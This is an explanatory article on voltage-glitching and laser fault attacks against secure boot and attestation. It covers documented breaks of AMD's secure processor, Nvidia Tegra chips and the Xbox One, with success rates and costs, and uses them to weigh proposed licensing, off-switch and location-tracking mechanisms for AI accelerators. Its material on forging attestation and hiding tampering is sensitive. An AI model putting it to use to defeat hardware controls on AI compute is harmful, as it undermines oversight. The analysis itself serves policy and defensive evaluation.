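# Physical and fault-injection attacks on secure hardware, and what they imply for detecting tampering with AI chips

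## What a secure chip relies on, and what a silently enforcing AI chip would add

A secure chip is a processor, or part of one, that keeps secrets and enforces rules even against the person holding the device. The chip in a bank card keeps its payment key secret from the cardholder. A games console runs only software that its maker has approved, and a phone won't start an altered operating system. Hobbyists, academic researchers and criminals have broken many of these chips. Some used fault injection, which means disturbing the chip electrically or with light to cause an error at a chosen moment. Others read secrets through a side channel, which is a leak through timing, power use or memory traffic. Still others found a mistake in code that the manufacturer could no longer change.

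Policy researchers now propose similar protections for AI accelerators, the data-centre chips (Nvidia's GPUs, for example) that train and run AI models. Such a chip would stop or slow drastically if its owner exceeded some limit. The owner might be a large company or a government with good reason to defeat the limit, so the closest thing to a test of the idea is the history of successful attacks on consoles, phones and servers. That history gives some evidence of how much an attack costs and whether anyone besides the attacker finds out.

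### From power-on to a signed statement

Most of a chip's protections depend on what happens just after it powers on. Designs differ, but typically a reset circuit first keeps the processor from running until the voltage and clock are stable. Small circuits then copy the values of the chip's fuses into registers. Fuses are bits that the manufacturer can write once and nobody can change back, and they hold keys, permanent locks, and settings such as whether the debugging port is open. If the supply voltage dips while the fuses are being copied and one is misread, the chip can start in the wrong configuration even if its software has no flaws.

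The processor then fetches its first instruction from the boot ROM, code fixed in the silicon at manufacture. No earlier code runs that could check the boot ROM. Everything that runs later depends on the boot ROM being free of mistakes, and any mistake found after the chips ship stays in all of them.

The boot ROM's main job is to load the next program, a bootloader, usually from ordinary flash memory that anyone with a soldering iron can rewrite. It therefore checks the bootloader's digital signature before running it. The manufacturer signs the bootloader with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the chip holds the matching public key, or a short fingerprint (a hash) of that key, in its fuses. The boot ROM hashes the bootloader and checks the signature over the hash. On many chips it also compares the version number with a counter in the fuses, so that nobody can reinstall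 an old, flawed release. If the checks pass, it runs the bootloader; otherwise it stops. The bootloader checks the firmware in the same way, and the firmware checks the operating system. This chain is called secure boot. It relies on the mathematics of signatures, which attackers usually don't attack, and on the manufacturer keeping its private key secret. It also relies on the chip correctly running the few instructions at each link that act on the result of the check, a yes or no in a register, because an attacker who can corrupt those instructions doesn't need the key.

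Secure boot keeps unapproved code out, but it tells nobody what ran. Many chips therefore keep a running record as well. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and folds the result into a register that software can extend but cannot set:

$$R_k = H(R_{k-1} \,\|\, H(\text{code}_k)), \qquad R_0 = 0 \text{ at reset}$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "joined to". Because $H$ is one-way, a rogue program that has already been recorded in the register cannot restore the value that an approved start-up would have produced. The record is only as trustworthy as the first stage that writes to it, which is again the boot ROM.

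The last step is attestation, a signed statement about which hardware and software the chip is running. An outsider sends a random number $n$, called a nonce, and the chip returns

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(n \,\|\, R \,\|\, \text{id})$$

where $sk$ is the attestation key, a secret whose public counterpart the manufacturer has certified. The outsider checks the certificate and the signature, finds its own $n$ inside (which rules out a recording) and compares $R$ with the value that approved software should produce. All of this relies on the attestation key never having left the chip. The signature proves that somebody with the key computed it and gives no evidence of where. Whoever extracts the key can issue flawless statements about a machine that does not exist.

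An enclave, or trusted execution environment, applies the same machinery to a protected area of a running processor. In Intel's SGX, the best-known example, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory as it leaves the chip and stops the operating system from reading it. A customer can check an attestation and then run a computation on a cloud company's server without revealing the data to the company. The enclave's security boundary is the processor's package, so the memory modules and the wires to them are outside it. To keep this arrangement safe, the processor needs both encryption and freshness, the guarantee that data read back from memory is the latest version and not an old copy. Some designs leave out freshness.

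### What access an attack needs

Attacks on these parts differ most usefully in how close the attacker has to get.

| Access | What the attacker can do | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Run code on the machine or send it data, sometimes with administrator rights | An intact chip, perhaps some log entries |
| Brief physical access | Plug in a device, swap a memory module, restart the machine from other media | An intact chip, perhaps a foreign part in the machine |
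| Full possession | Open the case, attach wires, control voltage, clock and temperature, retry for weeks | A working chip, often with marks on the board or package |
| Destruction of the chip | Strip the package, photograph the layers, probe the wiring | No working chip, but possibly its secrets |

The rows also differ in how easily a successful attack can be repeated on other chips. A software exploit can be copied with almost no effort. An attack that requires possession has to start afresh on every chip, unless the first one yields something that the others share. Even an attacker who wants working chips may therefore gain from destroying one, if it contains a key common to the whole product line. An attack in one row can also enable an attack in another. A laborious physical attack on one device can expose its hidden code, and a flaw in that code may then let attackers compromise every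 device of that type through software alone.

Most security engineering assumes that the owner will help protect the hardware. A bank wants its servers intact, so its staff lock the room, install updates and report broken seals. A chip that enforces a rule on its owner has none of that help. The owner supplies the chip's electricity, cooling and network connection and can cut or disturb any of them. The owner can also buy spare chips to practise on and attack them without interruption. A failed attempt often means only a restart and a few seconds' delay, so a method that succeeds once in ten thousand tries may be good enough.

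Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that the chip has to stop by default and need fresh permission to continue, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. Engineers call this arrangement a deadman's switch.

### Two designs for a limit that reports nothing

Silent enforcement means a chip applies a rule locally and sends no usage or compliance reports. It keeps secure boot's local refusal from the start-up process above but omits attestation.

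Kulp and colleagues (2024), in the RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describe one version, offline licensing. The owner loads a signed licence, and the chip checks it and works at full speed until the licence expires. The chip then drops to about 1% of its performance, which makes it nearly useless for training a large model, but it can still accept a new licence. The scheme is "offline" because a licence is a small file and the chip needs no standing connection to whoever issued it. A similar proposal from the think tank CNAS (2024) would tie the chip's operation to a "security module" and a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. They would deny renewal to an owner who got the chip in breach of an export agreement or who refuses a legally required verification.

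*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, reports RAND's observation that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, to which a designer could add logic that reads a maximum from a licence. Ansari rates this as the weakest route against a determined owner, because firmware can reach those counters and Nvidia built them for debugging. A more general worry is that one well-placed fault can reverse a decision that depends on a single circuit, such as whether the licence is valid.

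Petrie's embedded off-switches are a response to that worry. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small "security blocks", spread among the ordinary logic and each working independently. A block performs a routine but necessary task, such as sending data packets left or right according to their address, and keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To fill the allowance, the block generates a 128-bit nonce, which is sent to an outside authoriser, normally through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to the allowance, which then drops by one with every operation. At zero the block stops doing its task. If that task is routing packets, the data are misrouted and the computation that depends on them fails.

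Several of these choices guard against a hostile owner. Counting operations removes the need for a clock, which the owner could slow or stop. Starting from zero at power-on means there is no stored balance to tamper with. The fresh nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, provided the random number generator works, and Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker biases one. A nonce is very unlikely to repeat by chance. Petrie assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years, and calculates a total of 36 trillion past licences and a probability of about $10^{-25}$ that a new nonce matches one of them. The correct total is 3.65 trillion, which puts the probability nearer $10^{-26}$ and does not change the conclusion.

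The blocks are also small. A compact signature-checking circuit takes roughly 9,000 gates, or about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 such blocks would use around 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

The security that the redundancy adds is less certain than its overhead. Petrie argues that cyber defenders normally have to win every time, but that here the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. If a fault got past any one block nine times in ten and the blocks failed independently, it would get past all of a thousand blocks with probability $0.9^{1000}$, about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because blocks that share a power supply undergo the same voltage drop at the same instant. The attacker also may not need to beat all the blocks at once, since a block that has wrongly accepted a licence keeps its allowance while the power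 stays on, and the attacker can move on to the next. Petrie's countermeasures address both problems by having the blocks make their checks at randomised times and having detectors reset the allowance when they sense a disturbance. The design exists only on paper, so how well these countermeasures would work has to be tested on a real chip. Petrie also notes that an attacker could rewrite the workload to use only pathways without a block, which an audit of the chip's layout would have to rule out.

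The design is meant to prevent attackers from unlocking chips at scale, so a laboratory that unlocked one chip after a year's work would not have defeated it. The main adversary is a clandestine project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A government attacking openly is the "ambitious" case.

Unlike nearly all the enclaves on record as broken, the block in Petrie's main design stores only a public key, wired into the circuit, so the chip holds no secret to steal. Anyone who stole the authoriser's signing key could license every chip that accepts it, so Petrie wants several parties to sign jointly and different batches to use different keys. Attestation cannot work this way, because a chip must hold a secret key to sign statements. Attackers would therefore naturally try to extract keys from a chip that reports, and use faults and circuit edits against a chip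 that only enforces.

The difference narrows with two of Petrie's back-up designs, which put secrets back on the chip in case public-key cryptography fails (to quantum computers, say). One gives each block its own secret 256-bit key. The other uses no cryptography. Instead, the authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block picks at random. Petrie allows for about 100 licences in five years, after which an eavesdropper would know half the bits and need around $2^{25}$ guesses to forge the next licence. That would take roughly a year if the block waits a second between tries.

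A third group of proposals would put the enforcing processor inside a sealed enclosure. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that any tampering that bypasses the check leave the device permanently inoperable.

Licensing does give some information to the authoriser who signs the licences. The authoriser learns how many the owner requested, and so has a ceiling on how much those chips can lawfully do, but learns nothing about what they computed. An owner who has defeated the check can stop requesting licences, and to the authoriser that chip then looks the same as one that has burned out or is sitting in a warehouse.

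### Chips that report where they are

The alternative is a chip that sends evidence out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists location verification alongside offline licensing as a separate mechanism, meant to help enforce export controls and to let owners prove that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. One method uses delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal outruns light, so a round trip of $t$ seconds puts the chip within a distance

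$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An answer after 10 milliseconds comes from no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. The policy proposal rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* holds that suppliers could introduce such checks with little delay, using functions already on advanced chips, whereas some other mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure.

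To defeat a reporting chip, an attacker must either stop the reports or forge them. Missing reports give whoever monitors the chip a reason to investigate. Forging reports requires the attestation key, and with that key an attacker could answer from a permitted country on behalf of a chip in a forbidden one.

Reporting is in commercial use. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US export-control agency, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, it is a free, open-source service that also displays a customer's whole fleet, monitors its health and checks the GPUs'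 integrity cryptographically. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具*, cautions against seeing the tool as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shut-off, and adds that NVIDIA gave no starting date for the requirement.

### The Chip Security Act, and what exists today

American legislation has so far followed the reporting model. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require chipmakers to build location-verification technology into their chips before exporting them. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act and once designed chips as a particle physicist, had told Reuters that he planned rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting. The Act includes only the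 tracking rules.

Later drafts of the bill require less of the chip itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported products, and periodic on-site audits count as one. Rehman objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move the evidence first. The other options include statements by companies and a signal the GPU sends when it comes online. Of these, only the signal requires anything from the hardware.

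The Act does not require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the Act, says that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it cites only says that nobody may construe the Act as requiring them.

Industry disputes that even tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a different account, which Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one side's memory of a private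 conversation, but it is easy to believe for ordinary tracking, because Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and announced later in November that it would require the tool at foreign neoclouds. However, it is little evidence that the tracking would survive an owner who attacks the chip.

In mid-November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a group of chip bills for that package, without naming them. The Act was still a proposal at that point. In the new year Foster intends to return to the other half of the original plan with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and require that licence to be checked before the chip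 could connect.

No AI accelerator on the market is publicly known to silently enforce a licence-based compute limit. Ansari puts on-chip metering, including Petrie's blocks, in the category "requires R&D", citing earlier work that found no functional prototypes. Ansari also repeats an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough of the world's chips would have it. CNAS notes that hardware operating licences already exist in some commercial settings. Nvidia has sold AI chips in China with slower links between them, but it set that limit before sale, and the limit involves no licence. The closest match is a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2021, which detected Ethereum mining and cut its own mining speed by about half without reporting to anyone. Within weeks, Nvidia had published a test driver that accidentally removed the limit.

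## Voltage glitching against secure boot

Voltage glitching can make correct code run incorrectly, so an attacker may not need a software mistake like the driver error that defeated the mining limit on Nvidia's 2021 graphics card. The attacker very briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage, usually by lowering it, at the moment when the chip checks whether to trust the next program. This requires full possession of the device and some soldering, but the equipment is cheap. Researchers have used voltage glitching to defeat secure boot on server processors, car computers and games consoles.

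### Why a voltage drop produces a wrong value

A digital chip works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, small storage cells called flip-flops capture the values at their inputs and hold them until the next tick. Between ticks, those values pass through chains of logic gates, which compute the inputs for the next row of flip-flops. The result has to arrive slightly before the tick, because a flip-flop needs a steady input for a short "setup time" in order to capture it. Leaving aside the small delay of the flip-flops themselves, the chip computes correctly only while

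$$T_{\text{clock}} \ge t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}}$$

holds for the slowest path in use.

Gates slow down when the voltage falls, because their transistors deliver less current. A common approximation is

$$t_{\text{logic}} \propto \frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{\alpha}}$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ is the threshold at which a transistor starts to conduct, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 1 and 2. Take a chip that normally runs at 1.0 volt, with a threshold of 0.3 volts and $\alpha = 1.3$. A drop to 0.7 volts makes its logic about 45% slower, and a drop to 0.5 volts makes it about two and a half times slower. If the slowest path and the setup time together normally fill 80% of the clock period, the drop to 0.7 volts stretches them to about 116%. The flip-flop then captures whatever is on the wire at the tick, perhaps a value left over from the previous step. Shorter paths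 still finish in time, so most of the chip carries on as usual and treats the wrong value like any other.

A flip-flop that samples its input while the input is changing can also hover between 0 and 1 before settling, a condition called metastability. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, compares it to a ball balanced on a hilltop that may roll down either side. Metastability is one reason the same glitch can give different results on different tries. The survey also cites experiments in which voltage glitches and clock glitches produced identical faults. That supports the timing explanation, since a clock glitch breaks the same inequality by shortening $T_{\text{clock}}$ instead of lengthening $t_{\text{logic}}$.

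A drop in supply voltage affects every circuit on that supply, so the attacker can't aim it at one spot, as they could with a laser. The attacker aims by timing instead, and must also choose the drop's depth and duration. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical pattern, in which a weak glitch has no effect, a strong one crashes or resets the chip, and the useful faults lie in a narrow band between the two. The band is hard to predict for a commercial chip whose internal design is secret, so attackers find it by trial and error.

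### How one wrong value skips a signature check

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the boot ROM calls a function that checks the bootloader's signature and stores its result in a register, with zero meaning failure. If the register holds zero, the next instruction jumps to code that reports an error and stops. The instruction after that starts the bootloader. If a glitch makes the processor skip the jump, it continues to that instruction and starts the unsigned bootloader. The signature check ran properly and returned the right result, so a longer key or a better signature scheme would have made no difference.

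Any decision that depends on one or two instructions is vulnerable to the same attack. Several researchers glitched the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch, at the instruction that hides the boot ROM from later software. The fault let them read the boot ROM's code and search it for ordinary bugs, although it did not itself run an unauthorized program.

### The arithmetic of repetition

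Most glitches fail. Suppose each start-up gives the attacker a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. All of $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. When $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and each attempt takes 3 seconds, the average time to success is about 3.5 days. The attacker has a 50% chance of success within 2.4 days and a 95% chance within 10.4 days, and a small controller can repeat the attempts unattended. For this reason, Liu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its average time to success. In their example, a method that works 1% of the time at 10 tries a minute takes 10 minutes on average, while one that works 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tries a minute takes one minute.

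If an attack needs two faults in the same start-up, its chance of success is the product of their probabilities. How much this protects the chip depends on how rarely each fault succeeds. If each succeeds 1% of the time, both succeed once in 10,000 start-ups, which takes about 8 hours at 3 seconds per start-up. If each succeeds once in 100,000 start-ups, the attack takes about 950 years.

The multiplication also assumes that a restart erases the effect of the first fault. If the chip kept that effect, the attacker could induce the first fault and then work on the second. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the two together would take about 200 attempts, or 10 minutes. Petrie's security blocks would give an attacker this advantage for as long as the power stays on.

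### AMD's secure processor

AMD's Epyc server processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, that starts first and holds the keys for a feature called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). SEV encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company's administrators cannot read it. Buhren and Krachenfels broke this core on all three generations of Epyc that supported SEV at the time (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3) in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021).

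The core's boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a rewritable flash chip and compares the key's hash with one stored in the ROM. The researchers put their own public key in the flash, signed their own firmware with the matching private key, and lowered the voltage during the comparison. When the glitch worked, the core accepted their key, and the firmware's signature then passed without further interference. They lowered the voltage by sending commands to the motherboard's voltage regulator, a method others had already used against Intel's SGX.

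The equipment cost about $42. Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, or just over 1,100 attempts an hour. The researchers spent about half an hour on each processor narrowing down the settings by hand, and an automatic search then found a first success in less than six hours. With the final settings, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded. The average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, whereas the formula above predicts about 27 and 41 minutes from the same success rates. Successes were unevenly spread over time, so the attempts are only approximately independent, and Buhren and Krachenfels decline to give a worst-case figure.

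They ran their own code on the core and extracted its attestation keys. An attacker who does this at home to any one suitable Epyc processor can forge reports that appear to come from a genuine protected machine. In one scenario, the attacker uses a forged report to get a remote customer to trust a malicious helper program for moving virtual machines between servers, which then decrypts the customer's memory. The attacker needs administrator control over the customer's server, but not physical access to it.

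AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys. In SEV-SNP, the version of SEV that came with Zen 3, the attestation key depends on the firmware's version numbers, so that an update retires the old key. For the first of these numbers, $v$, the chip takes a secret $s_{255}$ derived from its fuses and hashes it $255 - v$ times:

$$s_v = H^{\,255-v}(s_{255})$$

Because the hash is one-way, firmware that holds $s_v$ can compute the secrets of older versions but not of newer ones. But the boot ROM takes $v$ from the header of the program it is loading, and an attacker who can sign that program can write any number there. When the researchers set it to 255, the boot ROM passed their program the secret at the top of the chain, from which they could derive valid keys for every possible firmware version. An attacker would therefore still have valid keys after any firmware update. The researchers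 concluded that SEV's remote attestation "must be considered broken" on all three generations. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave them no official statement on the attack.

### Nvidia's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2 is an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes infotainment systems. While reading the unprotected part of its boot ROM, Bittner and colleagues found a loader meant for Nvidia's own testing. It accepts a program over a serial connection and runs it with the highest privileges after verifying only a simple checksum. In shipped chips, the fuses are set so that the boot ROM skips this loader. The boot ROM uses conditional jumps to check the fuses, and a fault in either of two of these jumps gives access to the loader.

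The first two successes came roughly eight hours into an automated search. After the researchers narrowed the timing, the loader opened within ten seconds, and usually within two. They then read out the whole boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next stages of start-up. Most of the effort came before the search, when the researchers worked out how the chip starts and which of its power supplies feeds the boot processor. Leaked source code for related Nvidia chips helped them a great deal.

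The glitch has no lasting effect, so anyone who wants to run altered software on the chip has to repeat it at every start. Each repetition takes two seconds, so this is not a great obstacle. Bittner and colleagues point out that a small implant on the board could do it automatically, as modification chips for the Nintendo Switch already do.

Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable too, and told the researchers that all newer ones contain countermeasures. The leaked code lends some support to that last claim, since the part written for a revised Tegra X1 included most of the standard software defences, none of which the X2 had.

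### The Xbox 360 and the Xbox One

Hackers broke Microsoft's Xbox 360 by disturbing its reset line instead of its power supply. According to Bittner and colleagues, they noticed that a very short pulse on the line did not reset the processor completely, and they used this to skip the signature check on the second bootloader. (The console has since also fallen to software alone. Rob (2026), in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years*, reports that the new method exploits the slowness of a mechanical hard drive.)

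The Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted attacks for more than 12 years. This was partly because Microsoft protected each layer of the console's software separately and tied it to keys that changed between versions, according to the conference abstract on Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Breaking one version therefore did not help an attacker run or decrypt the next. The boot ROM of the console's security processor was the only critical code without this protection, because Microsoft could not replace it. In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at the RE//verse conference that two voltage glitches could defeat it. He used voltage glitching because reset glitching was not possible on this console, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*.

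The boot ROM held only about 19 kilobytes of program code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists its other defences, including error-correcting codes on the instructions the processor fetches, disabled debugging ports and random delays during start-up. A circuit called a memory protection unit also restricted which regions of memory a program could use.

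Gaasedelen's first glitch skipped the loop that sets up the memory protection unit. The second came later in the same start-up, while the boot ROM was copying the next bootloader's header, which Gaasedelen had written, from flash. It corrupted the processor's registers so that the processor jumped to an address taken from the header. With memory protection off, the processor ran part of the header as code before the boot ROM had enforced any signature check.

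Each glitch worked about 1% of the time, so the pair worked about once in 10,000 start-ups. Finding the right settings took much longer. Gaasedelen had to build instruments to track the chip's activity from outside through its power use and other signals. Gaasedelen then ran campaigns of between 100,000 and several million restarts. At 3 seconds each, a million restarts would take about five weeks.

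The glitch gives an attacker complete control of the 2013 Xbox One, including the ability to run unsigned code at every level and access the decrypted firmware and games, and Microsoft cannot patch it. Most owners still will not try it. Pure Xbox (2026) notes that the glitch is very difficult, needs several hardware modifications and works only on the 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and X.

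The 12 years probably overstate how hard the chip was to break, because hackers had less reason to attack this console than others. A commenter in Hacker News' *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* points out that anyone could register a developer account and run home-made software on it, and recalls a Microsoft developer saying this was meant to deter hacking. Most of the console's games also ran on ordinary PCs, often in better versions. The owner of a restricted AI chip would have a much stronger motive to break it.

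### Automated search

In all these attacks, the search for working settings took hours or more, and GlitchLab shows that software can shorten it. Hossain and colleagues at Keysight, which sells test equipment, built the system for security evaluation, but they acknowledge that attackers could use it too. An ordinary automated search records only whether a glitch worked, while GlitchLab sorts each result into one of five classes, including a normal run, a crash and a fault of the wrong kind. It then uses the class to choose the settings for the next attempt. A crash, for example, suggests that the glitch was too strong.

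The researchers tested two versions of the search on three boards of the same model, against an encryption routine, a password check and a program loop. Both versions found a usable fault in all ten campaigns on each program. The median time to find one ranged from about 2 seconds for the loop to 142 seconds for the slower version on the password check. Two standard optimisation methods never got past the password check in 5,000 attempts. On the encryption routine, one version could repeat the fault in 60% of its attempts after a few seconds of learning, but its rate on the password check was 3.4%.

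The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard methods, because GlitchLab started with a time window roughly 10 to 100 times narrower than theirs. The reported times also exclude the work needed to find that window. In one approach, a language model, Grok 4.6, ranked candidate windows using measurements of the chip's power use. In two tests, this ranking led to the target in 18 and 84 attempts, compared with 129 and 205 for a simpler ranking.

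A test board with an accessible power supply is also a much easier target than a hardened boot ROM, and Hossain and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over to other chips. But GlitchLab suggests that the tuning stage, which took the AMD and Tegra researchers most of a working day, will not remain much of a barrier. An attacker would still have to understand the target's start-up code and prepare the board.

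### Detectors, delays and repeated checks

Smartcard makers have built voltage monitors into their chips for years. A monitor raises an alarm when the supply voltage leaves its normal range, and the chip can then reset or shut down. Larger chips have several power supplies, and Nvidia has patented a design in which circuits on one supply monitor the voltage of another, so that a glitch is less likely to disable the circuit meant to detect it. Buhren and Krachenfels find this promising, as do Bittner and colleagues, but both groups warn that some shapes of glitch may cause a fault without triggering the alarm.

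How much a detector helps depends on what the chip does after an alarm. If the chip only restarts, the attacker loses one attempt. Suppose instead that it locks itself permanently after 1,000 alarms and the detector catches every failed glitch. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, the attacker would have about a 1% chance of success on each chip and would use up roughly a hundred chips per success, plus those lost while looking for the settings. But ordinary power disturbances could eventually disable innocent owners' chips too.

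Random delays make it harder to hit the right instruction. If the instruction can fall at any of 100 equally likely moments and the glitch covers only one, the success rate drops a hundredfold, and the attack in the earlier example takes nearly a year instead of 3.5 days. But the delays only help if the attacker can't tell when they end. The Xbox One had random delays, but Gaasedelen timed the glitches from signals the chip gave off as it ran.

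Programmers can also make the chip check a decision more than once, so the attacker needs several faults. Representing "yes" and "no" by values that differ in many bits helps too. Liu and colleagues give the example of two eight-bit codes that differ in every position, so no single flipped bit can turn one into the other. A program can also count its own steps to confirm that it has skipped none. According to the survey, experts generally consider it too complex to tune several glitches together. Gaasedelen tuned two together, so a second check is a weaker barrier than that view implies, at least where each fault succeeds as often as 1% of the time.

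Protecting the voltage regulator is less useful. A chip could block commands to the regulator that lack a valid cryptographic code, but an attacker can replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the chip would make the supply hard to reach, but an attacker could still cause faults from outside with a pulse from a magnetic coil. Liu and colleagues estimate that the equipment for this costs from $4,000 to more than $10,000, compared with $50 to $600 for voltage or clock glitching.

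The later Xbox One models may be immune because of defences of this kind. Another commenter in the same Hacker News discussion, summarising the end of Gaasedelen's talk, writes that later chips have more built-in protection against glitches and that Gaasedelen did not investigate the current generation of consoles. This second-hand account is a reason to think the same attack will not work on those models, but it is little evidence of how well they would resist someone who spent as long on them as Gaasedelen spent on the original.

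### What a glitch leaves behind

A successful glitch causes a momentary error but leaves no lasting change in the silicon, and the corrupted values disappear when the power goes off. Someone who later examined the transistors under a microscope would therefore find no evidence of the attack.

The circuit board usually shows signs of the attack. Buhren and Krachenfels soldered wires to the lines that control the voltage regulator and rewrote the flash chip. Bittner and colleagues removed several capacitors that would have smoothed out the glitch and soldered a transistor in their place. The hardware modifications that Pure Xbox mentions for the Xbox One attack would probably be visible too. An inspector who opened the case could spot such changes unless the attacker had repaired them. However, the controller for the AMD attack is small enough to fit inside a standard server. An attacker could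 also move the chip to a purpose-built board, so that the original board showed only marks from removing and refitting the chip.

Failed attempts are a second possible sign. The researchers made 486,695 attempts on AMD's Zen 3 processor, equivalent to nearly 18 days of continuous restarts. A boot ROM that crashes or halts keeps no log of the failure, so only equipment outside the chip could count the restarts or detect that a server is taking half an hour to start. In a data centre, that equipment normally belongs to the operator, who may be the attacker.

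Attestation may not reveal the attack either. On the AMD processors, altered SEV firmware did not change the measurement of the customer's virtual machine, so the customer's check still passed. An attacker who only wanted the attestation key could, once they had it, restore the original firmware, remove the wires and put the server back into service.

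## Laser faults and direct reading of the silicon

A voltage glitch disturbs every circuit on the same supply, so a detector may be able to detect it. A laser can change a single bit while barely affecting the supply, but the attacker has to open the chip's package first. With the right microscope, an attacker can also read stored bits directly from the silicon without injecting a fault. Researchers have used both methods on the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, simple processor) that sells for about a dollar. Its maker, Raspberry Pi, invited outsiders to break it and published the results.

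### How light flips a chosen bit

A photon can knock an electron loose in silicon if it carries at least about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy is $E = hc/\lambda$, so its wavelength $\lambda$ has to be shorter than about 1,100 nanometres, in the near infrared. The loose electrons let a brief current flow through a transistor that is supposed to be off.

A register typically stores each bit in a loop of two inverters. Each inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so the two keep each other's output steady. Light on one of the switched-off transistors can pull an inverter's output toward the opposite value. If that lasts long enough for the other inverter to respond, the loop flips to the opposite state and stays there after the light is gone.

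Metal wiring covers the transistors on the front of a chip and blocks the light, so attackers usually aim from the back, through the silicon itself. The light weakens on the way:

$$I(z) = I_0\, e^{-z/d}$$

Here $I_0$ is the intensity entering the silicon, $z$ is the thickness it crosses, and $d$ is a distance that depends on the wavelength. If $d$ is 100 micrometres, only 5% of the light gets through 300 micrometres of silicon, but 61% gets through 50 micrometres. Some attackers therefore grind the back of the chip thinner.

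### Finding where to aim

A lens cannot focus infrared light to a spot much smaller than a micrometre. The RP2350's silicon measures about 2.2 by 2.5 millimetres, so a grid with one-micrometre steps has 5.5 million positions. At one pulse a second, a full scan would take 64 days, and if a fault works only at a certain moment, the attacker would need a new scan for each moment they wanted to try.

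An attacker can shorten the search by photographing the light that the chip itself emits. When a transistor switches, a few of the electrons passing through it gain enough energy to give off a photon. This light is extremely faint, but a sensitive infrared camera can collect enough of it through the back of the chip if the chip repeats the same operation many times. The attacker takes one picture while the chip repeatedly uses a certain register and another while it does not, then subtracts one from the other. The areas that remain bright are probably the register or the circuits around it. Because the layout is the same on every chip of that version, the attacker can make this map on a spare chip.

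### The first RP2350 challenge

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a 128-bit secret from the RP2350's fuses within a month. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, nobody managed it, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each. A fifth attack came from Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip.

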